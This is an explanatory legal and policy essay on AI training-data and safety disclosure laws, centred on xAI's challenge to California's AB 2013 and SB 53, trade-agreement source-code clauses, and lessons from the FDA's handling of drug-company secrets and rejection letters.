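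Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build an office tower on top of it. New York refused permission because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking after considering three factors: the economic impact on the owner, how much the rule interfered with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action.

Suppose a state required every developer to publish the exact percentage of its training data that is synthetic. AB 2013 requires developers to say only whether they used any. A developer whose training data is 40% synthetic sues, saying it spent $100 million learning how to make and use such data.

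Its economic loss depends on how much of that work a rival could skip by knowing the number. A rival would learn that a good model can be trained on a lot of synthetic data, but not which model generated the data, what instructions that model received, or how engineers removed bad examples. Most of the $100 million was probably spent on those. The loss would be larger if competitors all believed that more than 10% synthetic data ruined a model. The state could reduce the loss by accepting a range, such as 25% to 50%.

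The developer's expectations depend partly on dates, as Monsanto's did. If it settled on its mixture in 2023, no law required disclosure, but no government had promised not to require it later. If it did so in 2025, AB 2013 had already been enacted, so a law requiring more detail about synthetic data would not have been much of a surprise.

The character of the action partly favours the state, because the rule would apply to the whole industry and might help users judge whether a model had inherited mistakes from another model. The developer could reply that few consumers would know how to use the figure, that its rivals certainly would, and that the state could obtain it through a confidential report instead.

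A court would probably find no taking here, mainly because a single percentage reveals so little. A duty to publish the instructions and filters behind the data would be much closer to forcing disclosure of the cigarette recipes. Cases between these two are hard to predict because the Supreme Court has never said how much weight each factor should get.

### Three tests for compelled speech

A disclosure law that exposes no trade secrets can still be struck down under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech. Courts use three tests for laws that compel speech, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains how much depends on which one a judge chooses.

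By default, courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Even a requirement to state facts can fail. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their collections had gone to charity.

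Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980) concerned a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. Under the test from that case, known as intermediate scrutiny, the government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

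*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) sets the most lenient test. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe him no fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose that possibility. Under the test, a state can compel a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

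Under *Zauderer*, California could probably win a challenge to AB 2013's requirement that developers disclose the sources of their training data by pointing out that buyers of many products like to know what went into them. Under strict scrutiny, xAI could suggest less intrusive methods, such as having the state test chatbots itself and publish the results, and California would have to explain why those would not work. The outcome under *Central Hudson* is less certain because it may depend on evidence about what consumers do with the training data summaries.

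The boundaries between the tests have become less clear since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in pregnancy centres because they concerned abortion, a controversial subject. Lower courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones but rejected cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Judges also disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies only to disclosures that prevent deception.

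### xAI's case against AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a short statement about its training data, which it said contained no trade secrets. It still wanted protection because California might decide that the statement was too thin.

In its motion of 16 January 2026, xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets. Its best argument concerns sources. Any developer training a model to answer legal questions would collect material from court websites, but a less obvious archive might make its model better. If the developer had to name that archive, rivals could get the same material. xAI also described its precautions, including confidentiality agreements, security drills, and access that expires when a project ends.

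xAI argued that AB 2013 was a per se taking because it destroyed the right to exclude others, and that even if it was not, it was a taking under the *Penn Central* test. xAI began developing models in March 2023, ten months before legislators introduced the bill, and the law covers models released since January 2022. The company said it could not have expected California to eliminate property that the state's trade secret law recognised. It added that the disclosures would mainly benefit its competitors, because consumers care about how well a model performs.

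In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that a "high-level summary" would reveal many trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries, and Hattingh thinks it would be very unusual for information at that level of detail to be a trade secret. He knows of nobody who has won a per se takings claim over trade secrets.

Hattingh also thinks a developer in 2023 should have expected regulation. California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, among other things. *Monsanto* supports his view to some extent. In that case, a specific guarantee helped the company, but a general criminal statute did not. California's trade secret statute gives a company remedies against people who misappropriate its information, but it does not promise that the legislature will never require disclosure. In that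 respect it is more like the general criminal statute than the specific guarantee.

xAI's strongest point on expectations is the law's retroactive reach. A developer can avoid a new condition by leaving the California market, but it cannot go back and withdraw a model it released in 2023. Hattingh concedes that this makes it harder for California to present disclosure as a condition that companies accept by doing business in the state.

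### The order of 4 March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. To get a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it would probably win the case. Bernal did find that xAI had standing to sue, because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it.

The takings claim failed because xAI had said too little about its own data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal noted that xAI acknowledged much overlap between developers' datasets. xAI argued that the differences were valuable, but it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Ninth Circuit precedent requires a company to identify a trade secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field.

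Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, so xAI can try again with specifics. Federal courts can let parties file sensitive material under seal, so the company may be able to provide those specifics without making them public. If the law would make xAI name an unusual data source, it could identify that source to the judge and explain what a rival would gain from knowing it.

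On speech, Bernal started from the rule that requirements to disclose information to the public normally face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He concluded that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech because it gives people information for choosing between AI models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI had argued that the law's real purpose was to eliminate bias and influence what models say. Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this, and noted that the passage about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

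The judge then had to choose between the two more lenient tests, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. Extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 does not regulate advertisements.

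Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He left open whether they would help with important decisions and whether California had demanded more than it needed. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on its speech claim, but not a likelihood. He also rejected, for now, the claim that the law was too vague to obey. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. The parties still have to argue over whether data used in "development" includes more than data used in "training".

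### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief, as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The company set out its objection to Bernal's approach at greater length in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed with the Supreme Court in a related case about drug prices.

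xAI objects that his approach has no limit. Almost any fact about a product might influence a decision to buy it. If that makes the fact commercial speech, xAI argues, a state could force Rolex to explain how it chooses who may buy its scarcest watches, or a carmaker to admit that it prefers a competitor's SUV. The state could then defend the requirement as a way to inform buyers, which every disclosure does by definition. xAI would limit commercial speech to speech that proposes a sale. It also argues that if Oregon, the state in the drug-price case, banned drug companies from publicly justifying their prices, courts would surely apply strict scrutiny. In its view, a duty to justify prices should not face an easier test.

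California replied that information that helps people choose between products is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit group that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society organisations, compared the summaries to the ingredient list on a food packet. Such lists do not propose a sale either, and manufacturers often have commercial reasons to dislike them. The group noted that xAI's own lawyer had compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing that the ingredients were secret.

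Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also urged the court to apply *Zauderer*, which the Ninth Circuit has applied before in cases that did not involve deception. Under that standard, California could win without proving how many consumers read the summaries. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speech against government control, also asked for a relaxed standard (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

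xAI's warning about limits is a fair criticism of the definition of commercial speech, but it overlooks the protection that the tests still provide. A carmaker's view of a competitor's SUV is an opinion, so *Zauderer* would not cover it, and *Central Hudson* allows a court to reject demands that go further than they need to. That protection is only as strong as the judges who apply it, though. If they accept consumer information as a sufficient goal in itself, it becomes difficult to say that any informative disclosure is excessive.

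A Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The panel will decide only whether to suspend the law while the case continues in the lower court, but its view on which test applies would carry over to the final judgment.

### The drug-price case at the Supreme Court

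The Supreme Court could change the answer before the xAI case ends. Bernal relied heavily on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision upholding an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report how they arrived at certain prices. The state publishes the reports and may include trade secrets if it decides the public interest requires disclosure. The industry's trade association, PhRMA, has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*.

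On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) notes that the Court does this in only about a dozen of the thousands of cases it receives each term. The request suggests serious interest but does not mean that the Court will take the case. If it did take the case and limited commercial speech to sales proposals, Bernal's choice of test would lose its main basis. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that older Ninth Circuit decisions would still support California, but a contrary Supreme Court ruling would override them.

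The Oregon decision also bears on takings. The Ninth Circuit held that drug companies could not reasonably expect secrecy because their industry is so heavily regulated. California borrowed this argument, telling Bernal that xAI should have expected closer regulation even though generative AI was new. xAI objects that Monsanto won on part of its data even though pesticides were also heavily regulated, but Monsanto won only for the years in which the government had explicitly promised confidentiality. A different weakness in California's argument is that AI was hardly regulated when xAI started work.

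### Consequences for laws that exempt trade secrets

California's SB 53, the law on frontier safety documents, lets developers redact trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, says such provisions reduce exposure to takings claims. A developer that can redact its trade secrets will struggle to argue that the state has taken them. Hattingh adds that the public interest is more obvious under SB 53 than under AB 2013, since SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks.

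Redaction does not answer a compelled-speech claim, and SB 53 may be more vulnerable to such a claim than AB 2013. AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose facts, while a safety framework under SB 53 has to explain the developer's judgements about which risks are catastrophic and whether its safeguards are adequate. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to another California law, which required online services to report the risks their products posed to children. The court objected that companies had to "opine" on harmful content. A developer could raise a similar objection to assessing biological risk.

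California would have a decent reply, because SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds and describe its own safeguards, and few people dispute that mass death is harmful. In a 2024 case about social media, the Ninth Circuit also suggested that a state could require companies to publish content policies they already have. But SB 53 requires developers to write a framework covering ten topics, including some on which they may have had no policy. If the panel in *xAI v. Bonta* reads commercial speech narrowly, the next suit could be against SB 53. Courts in New York and Illinois, which belong to other circuits, would not have to follow the panel's reading.

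A trade secret exemption can also make it harder to require disclosure later. The pesticide law contained such an exemption from 1972 to 1978, and the data that Monsanto submitted in those years stayed protected after Congress removed the exemption. Hattingh warns that AI developers are forming their expectations of confidentiality now. If California repealed SB 53's redaction rule in 2030, a developer might argue that it had relied on the rule when investing over the previous four years, and seek compensation.

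The strength of that claim is uncertain. The pesticide law promised to protect data that companies had given the government, whereas SB 53 permits developers to redact a document they publish themselves, which a court might not treat as a promise. Training methods also age quickly, so much of what a developer redacted in 2026 could be worth little by 2030. To guard against such a claim, a legislature could state in the statute that the right to redact may change, giving developers notice as Congress did for pesticide companies in 1978.

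### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Treaties also limit forced disclosure. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires governments to protect certain unpublished test data that companies submit to get drugs and farm chemicals approved, with an exception where disclosure is necessary to protect the public. TRIPS has no equivalent rule for AI. Newer trade agreements include clauses about software, written largely to stop governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over their technology as a condition of market access.

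The agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, has one of the broadest limits on forced disclosure of source code. A member country may not require access to source code owned by a company from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. A regulator or court may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding if it guards against unauthorised disclosure.

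The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, has a narrower ban on forced disclosure of source code. The ban covers only mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. The agreement lets governments require changes to source code that are needed to comply with the law, but it has no explicit exception for regulators who want to read the code, so they would have to rely on its general exceptions.

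The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom bans demands for source code whether or not they are a condition of sale. But it has a longer list of exceptions, which covers courts, competition authorities, and regulators who protect public safety online.

Critics think these clauses could obstruct AI audits. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued in a 2021 study for Germany's federation of consumer organisations that they could restrict the EU's freedom to require outside scrutiny of AI systems. One concern is that the USMCA's exception refers to a "specific investigation". A regulator that already suspects a company of breaking the law can clearly use the exception, but it is less clear whether a regulator could demand the code of every powerful model before release, or pass the code to a private auditor or university researcher. Software companies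 answer that "inspection" and "examination" are broad words, and that without these clauses governments could use safety reviews as a pretext for obtaining trade secrets.

The US government pushed for the source code clause in the USMCA, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for a similar clause in World Trade Organization talks on digital trade, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. The text those talks produced in July 2024 has no source code clause.

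The clauses would not help xAI against California, because they protect only companies from another member country. A US developer could benefit from the USMCA in Canada or Mexico, though it would normally have to persuade the US government to bring the complaint. None of the three agreements mentions model weights. Programmers do not write or read weights as they do source code, so a demand to inspect weights may fall outside the ban. A demand for the training code would fall within it much more clearly. Evaluators who test a model by asking it questions do not need access to its weights or training code.

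## How the FDA reviews drugs while keeping company secrets

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the US must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how it makes the drug and what happened to each patient in its main trials. If the FDA approves the drug, it publishes some of this information but keeps the manufacturing process secret indefinitely. People who want stricter oversight of AI often point to the FDA because it can keep a dangerous product off the market. Its handling of secrets is just as relevant, since the agency has had decades to learn what it can publish without destroying the value of companies' secrets.

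### What the company hands over

Suppose a company has developed a migraine pill and buys the active ingredient from a chemical manufacturer. To sell the pill, the company files a new drug application (NDA). The federal regulation *Content and format of an NDA* (eCFR) lists what the application must contain.

The manufacturing section covers every component the company uses to make the pill, including those that don't remain in the finished product. It describes how the manufacturer synthesises and purifies the active ingredient, and how the company controls and tests each stage. The company must also supply production records for the batches it used in certain studies. For commercial batches, it must supply either the master production record, including a description of the equipment, or an equally detailed description of the process. A competitor with these pages could skip much of the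 work of developing the process.

The clinical section of the application includes the plan and statistical analysis of every controlled trial relevant to the proposed use. The company must also include trials that it abandoned or never finished analysing. For the main trials, it submits tables with data on each patient. It normally adds the case forms of everyone who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event, including patients on a placebo. It must also submit any other relevant information it has obtained, including unpublished papers. A company therefore cannot lawfully leave unfavourable trials out of its application, although it can leave them out of the journals.

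The FDA can check much of this itself. It can request enough of the drug for its laboratories to run each test three times, and its statisticians can redo the company's calculations from the patient data.

The company prepares a complete archival copy of its application, a review copy with each technical section bound separately, and a field copy with the manufacturing details for inspectors. Chemists, toxicologists, doctors and statisticians each review their own section but can consult the archival copy for the rest. The FDA may also give a summary to an advisory committee of outside experts. The agency then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", usually called a rejection letter, which lists the problems that prevent approval. The company can fix these problems and resubmit the application.

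### What the public gets

If the FDA approves the migraine pill, it publishes the label, which tells doctors how to use the drug and what harm it can do. Federal law also requires the agency to post its "action package", which contains the reviewers' reports with confidential passages removed. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the deadline is 30 days after approval. The package includes a summary of important disagreements with the company and within the review team, and how the agency resolved them. *Now is the time to act on 32 FDA transparency reforms*, from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, counts the mandatory posting of these packages among the important gains of recent decades. Companies post summary results of most trials beyond the earliest stage on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website.

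| Information | What the FDA sees | What the public normally sees after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Full description and production records | Almost nothing |
| Trial results | Detailed reports, and data on each patient in the main trials | Summary results and the reviewers' analysis |
| Safety problems | All relevant information the company has | Warnings on the label, and the reviewers' discussion |
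| Reviewers' reasoning | Complete reviews | Redacted reviews |

The public does not routinely see the companies' full trial reports. In 2018 the FDA started a pilot that invited companies to let it publish parts of these reports, but only one drug went through it, and the agency ended the pilot in 2020.

### The rules that protect the secrets

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and many other kinds of confidential business information. It applies only to disclosures "not authorized by law". Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* warns AI companies that a new transparency law could authorize such disclosures, and the Act would then give them no protection.

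Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is narrower but stricter. It forbids anyone to reveal a trade secret about a "method or process" that the FDA obtained through its regulatory powers, except to department staff, to Congress or in certain court cases. The FDA could not add an exception by changing its own regulations. According to Baker Botts, agencies may not reveal drug production methods, but the FDA's statute permits it to disclose clinical trial data.

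The FDA has been more cautious with trial data than that reading requires. Its regulation, 21 CFR 20.61, defines a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device directly linked to making a product, so a trial result would seldom qualify. But the regulation also protects "confidential commercial information", which is valuable information that a business customarily keeps private. A 2010 FDA task force found that the agency put a "substantial amount" of what it received into this second category, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025).

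A separate regulation, 21 CFR 314.430, sets what the FDA may disclose before and after it approves a drug. Before approval, the FDA may not confirm that an application exists unless its existence is already public. Even if the company has announced its application, the agency may not release the data in it, though the Commissioner may disclose a summary of selected safety and efficacy data for a specific pending issue, such as an open advisory committee meeting (Code of Federal Regulations (2001)). After approval, the agency can release summaries of the safety and efficacy data, but manufacturing methods and exact formulas remain secret.

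The FDA's rules protect information about how a drug is made much more firmly than evidence about whether it works. The redaction rules in state AI laws such as California's SB 53 do not make this distinction.

### Argus Leader and Exemption 4

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, and commercial information that is "privileged or confidential". For decades, most courts treated information that companies were required to submit as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future.

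The Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. A grocers' association fought the release and won. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government "under an assurance of privacy". It did not decide whether information can be confidential without that assurance.

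The ruling makes it easier to withhold bad test results. Previously, a company that wanted to keep a required but embarrassing safety study secret had to explain how a competitor could use it. Now it may be enough that companies in the industry usually keep such studies private. Courts have also generally read the Trade Secrets Act to cover at least everything in Exemption 4, so a wider exemption leaves officials with less information they can choose to release, unless another law authorizes disclosure.

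A 2016 amendment limits the effect by letting an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the journalist Charles Seife sought trial records on eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug that the FDA had approved over objections from some of its own reviewers. A federal appeals court ruled against him, but it held that the relevant harm is to the company's commercial or financial interests, which brings back part of the old test.

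Companies do not give up confidentiality by making general statements about openness. Baker Botts cites a 2023 appeals court ruling, *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration*, on documents about Boeing's redesign of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. The court found that broad promises of "transparency" were not a promise to release the documents. An AI developer that advertises its commitment to transparency could still ask a federal agency to keep its safety tests confidential.

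### The drug master file

The company with the migraine pill may not know how its supplier makes the active ingredient, and the supplier may want to keep the process secret from the company. The FDA still needs the manufacturing details, so the supplier can send them directly to the agency in a drug master file.

The supplier then signs a letter that lets the FDA consult the file when it reviews the pill. The pill company cites the file in its application but does not see the secret parts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the ordinary disclosure rules still apply to the company, so permission to cite the file gives it no special right to read the contents. The FDA does not approve the file separately. If reviewers find a problem with the file, they send the details to the supplier and tell the company only that the file is deficient.

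Several customers can refer to the same file, so the supplier explains its process once, to the FDA, without disclosing it to each customer. The same arrangement could suit AI products built on another company's model. A hospital software firm that uses a frontier model cannot tell a regulator how the developer filtered the training data, because the developer will not tell the firm. The developer could file that information with the regulator and authorize the firm to cite it. This would work only if the regulator could evaluate the file and the developer had to update it when the model changed.

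### Data exclusivity

A company that makes a generic copy of a drug can show that its version is equivalent and rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the drug is safe and effective, instead of repeating the original trials. Data exclusivity delays when competitors can do this. If a drug has a new active ingredient, they generally cannot file an application that relies on the original data for five years, or four if they challenge a patent. New clinical trials for an existing drug can earn three years of exclusivity, and biological drugs such as antibodies get twelve. To claim the three-year period, according to eCFR, a company must certify that the trials were new and essential to approval. It must also show that it sponsored them or provided substantial support, which it can do by proving that it paid at least half the cost.

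Suppose the migraine trials cost $300 million. Without exclusivity or a patent, a competitor could use the published results to get its own version approved and save most of that sum. With exclusivity, the competitor can still read the results but must either wait or run its own trials, so the original company loses much less by publishing them.

Disclosure can still help a company's competitors. They can learn which dose worked and which patients to recruit, and might use detailed reports to seek approval in a country with weaker exclusivity rules. The US statute addresses this partly by delaying disclosure until the FDA could lawfully approve a generic copy. After that, safety and efficacy data that the agency had kept confidential become available on request, except in extraordinary circumstances.

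### Tamiflu and the unpublished trials

Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, partly because they believed it kept people out of hospital. The UK spent £424 million on it. An important source for that belief was a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche-funded trials, eight of which had never appeared in full in a journal.

In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed this out to Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Its reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, had relied on the article and could not verify it. They asked Roche for the full trial reports but received them only in 2013, after a public campaign by the medical journal *BMJ*. They had already obtained some parts from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union.

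Jefferson and colleagues' 2014 review used 20 trials of oseltamivir. The drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions, and they estimated that it caused vomiting in about one extra adult for every 22 treated.

Other researchers disagreed. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, whose work Roche had funded indirectly, analysed individual patient data and found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed flu. Access to the reports let outsiders check claims they had previously had to accept or reject on trust, though it did not end the argument.

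The FDA reviewed detailed, confidential trial data before approving Tamiflu, and the resulting US label stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Other public bodies could not see the evidence behind the FDA's caution, so they still relied on stronger claims in the published literature.

### Europe's publication of trial reports

The European Medicines Agency used to refuse requests for trial reports. It changed its position in 2010, after two Danish researchers who wanted reports on anti-obesity drugs complained to the European Ombudsman. In October 2016 it began publishing reports for newly evaluated drugs without waiting for a request.

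Companies could propose redactions but had to justify them, and the agency made the final decision. In the first year, it published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. It accepted roughly a quarter of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and only about 0.01% of the pages contained such redactions. These figures are good evidence that companies overclaim when they propose what to redact, though they concern trial reports, which contain few manufacturing secrets. The agency also removes information that could identify patients and does not publish patient-level data.

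Two drug companies argued in court that trial reports should be presumed confidential. The EU's highest court rejected that argument in 2020 and required companies to explain how releasing particular passages would harm them. Cost was a bigger obstacle to publication than these legal challenges. The European Medicines Agency suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and didn't begin to resume it, in stages, until 2023.

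The EMA also publishes reports on drugs it turns down. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* used such documents to study 47 unsuccessful applications from 2021 to 2025. Companies had withdrawn 31 of them before the agency's committee gave an opinion. Under the FDA's traditional rules, outsiders could not have done the same study in the US.

### What the FDA's rejection letters revealed

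FDA staff could compare the agency's confidential rejection letters with what companies told the public. A team led by Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The study, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), split each document into separate statements and looked for matches. The letters gave 687 reasons for refusing approval, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or about 14%, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner.

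BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reported that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters. For another 21%, they issued a press release that matched nothing in the letter.

The 14% figure probably makes companies look worse than they were, because a press release can hardly list every fault in an application. Other omissions are harder to excuse. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026), the FDA called for new clinical trials in 32 letters, and companies acknowledged this in press releases for only 59% of them. Seven letters cited higher mortality among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned it.

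In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters from 2020 to 2024 for drugs it later approved. That September it added 89 letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new letters promptly.

One of the 89 letters concerned patritumab deruxtecan, a lung cancer drug from Daiichi Sankyo and Merck. Daiichi had blamed the June 2024 rejection on manufacturing and said that the letter raised no issues with the efficacy or safety data in the application. Oncology Pipeline's *Real transparency on FDA rejections* calls this technically correct. But the FDA had also written that a separate trial, meant to confirm the drug's benefit, had missed a target at an interim check, and it advised the company to discuss alternative trials. Investors who read only Daiichi's statement would have missed this warning. The trial later met that target but failed to show that patients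 lived longer, and the companies withdrew the application.

Some letters contradicted the companies that received them, but Replimune had fairly described the FDA's rejection of its melanoma treatment and could use its letter to prove that.

Publication may also have changed what companies say. Disc Medicine released its own letter when it announced a rejection in February 2026. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, said she thought companies were now giving more detail, but she had seen no formal measurement. Someone could test this by repeating Lurie's comparison using the new letters.

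### The fight over publishing the letters

The legal basis for the policy was weak. The FDA had long maintained that it would need to change its regulations before publishing letters about unapproved drugs (CSPI, 2026), and it had not done so. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed drug company. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) reports that the firm had examined 127 letters about unapproved applications and found at least 36 that revealed an application nobody had publicly acknowledged.

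The petition argued that competitors could use the letters to avoid mistakes that had delayed the applicant by months and cost it a lot of money. It asked the FDA to follow the procedure the agency already uses when someone requests confidential records, in which it notifies the company, and the company can object and then go to court before the records are released. The petition did not accuse the FDA of publishing a trade secret, which fits the view of Miller, a speaker quoted in RAPS's *FDA Transparency*, that a rejection letter would rarely contain one. The company's stronger complaint was about confidential commercial information, such as the details of a trial's design.

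The FDA paused publication of its drug rejection letters in April. On 10 July, days after confirming the pause, it posted 14 more, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). PharmaVoice reported that some were so heavily redacted that whole sections were unreadable. The agency planned a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and its then commissioner, Marty Makary, had asked Congress for explicit authority to publish. By November, publication appeared to have stopped again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

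Redaction takes a lot of work. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019 and decided against publishing the letters, later wrote that the obstacle was the agency's limited resources and "never industry objections". When scientists requested the file behind the licence for Pfizer's Covid vaccine in 2021, the FDA offered to process 500 pages a month. At that rate, the file of more than 300,000 pages would have taken over 50 years. A judge ordered the agency to process 55,000 pages a month instead.

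Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and her co-authors suggest that the FDA copy the European procedure. In *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026), she describes a short process in which the company would identify each proposed redaction by page and line and explain it, and the FDA would decide. If the redacted letter was unreadable, the agency would publish a neutral summary. This resembles the review that Julius Hattingh proposed for AI safety documents, and Europe's experience suggests that it can work on a large scale if it is funded.

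### How well the comparison fits AI

The FDA gets candid information mainly because it can refuse approval. A drug company that withholds its manufacturing process from the agency cannot sell the drug. No state law on frontier AI requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so a developer that writes a vague framework can still sell its product.

Some proposals would grant this power. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. This would give officials access comparable to the FDA's and make the confidentiality rules much more important. Congress would have to decide whether to forbid officials to reveal certain secrets, as section 301(j) does,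 or only to punish unauthorized disclosure. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, that choice would also affect whether a developer could later claim compensation if officials published its secrets.

A regulator also needs people who can understand the secrets it receives. The FDA employs specialists in each part of an application, but it had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with the developers it oversaw, and staff who left might take what they had learned about one developer to its rival. *Safe before sale*, a 2023 study by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommended charging developers fees to fund expert regulators who would examine safety evidence directly. Drug companies already pay fees that fund much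 of the FDA's review work.

The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest when it comes to the product under review. A migraine pill has a fixed composition, and the company chooses its measure of success before the trial, such as the share of patients without pain after two hours, so a short public summary of the result is informative. A frontier model can do thousands of things, its developer may update it every few weeks, and SB 53 lets each developer define its own danger thresholds. Readers learn little from being told that a model passed a test they cannot see, but publishing the questions could let developers train their models to pass it.

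An AI regulator could set common thresholds and keep its own test questions secret. It could handle model updates by borrowing from the FDA's rules on medical devices. A 2022 law lets device makers get advance approval for specified future changes, and companies use it for devices that contain AI. This approach suits changes that a developer can describe beforehand, which may exclude the new abilities that worry people most.

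A leak of model weights would also do more harm than a leak of a drug's manufacturing file. A thief would need only enough computers to run the model, whereas someone who stole the drug file would still need a factory and, in the US, the FDA's approval. An AI regulator might therefore do better to inspect the weights on the developer's premises, much as FDA inspectors visit factories, than to collect copies.

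The FDA's separation of process from results fits AI fairly well. Officials could see a developer's full rule for filtering dangerous biology out of its training data but publish only how much the filter reduced the model's ability to answer dangerous questions. They would still have to withhold some results for safety reasons, such as details of what the model got right about making a pathogen.

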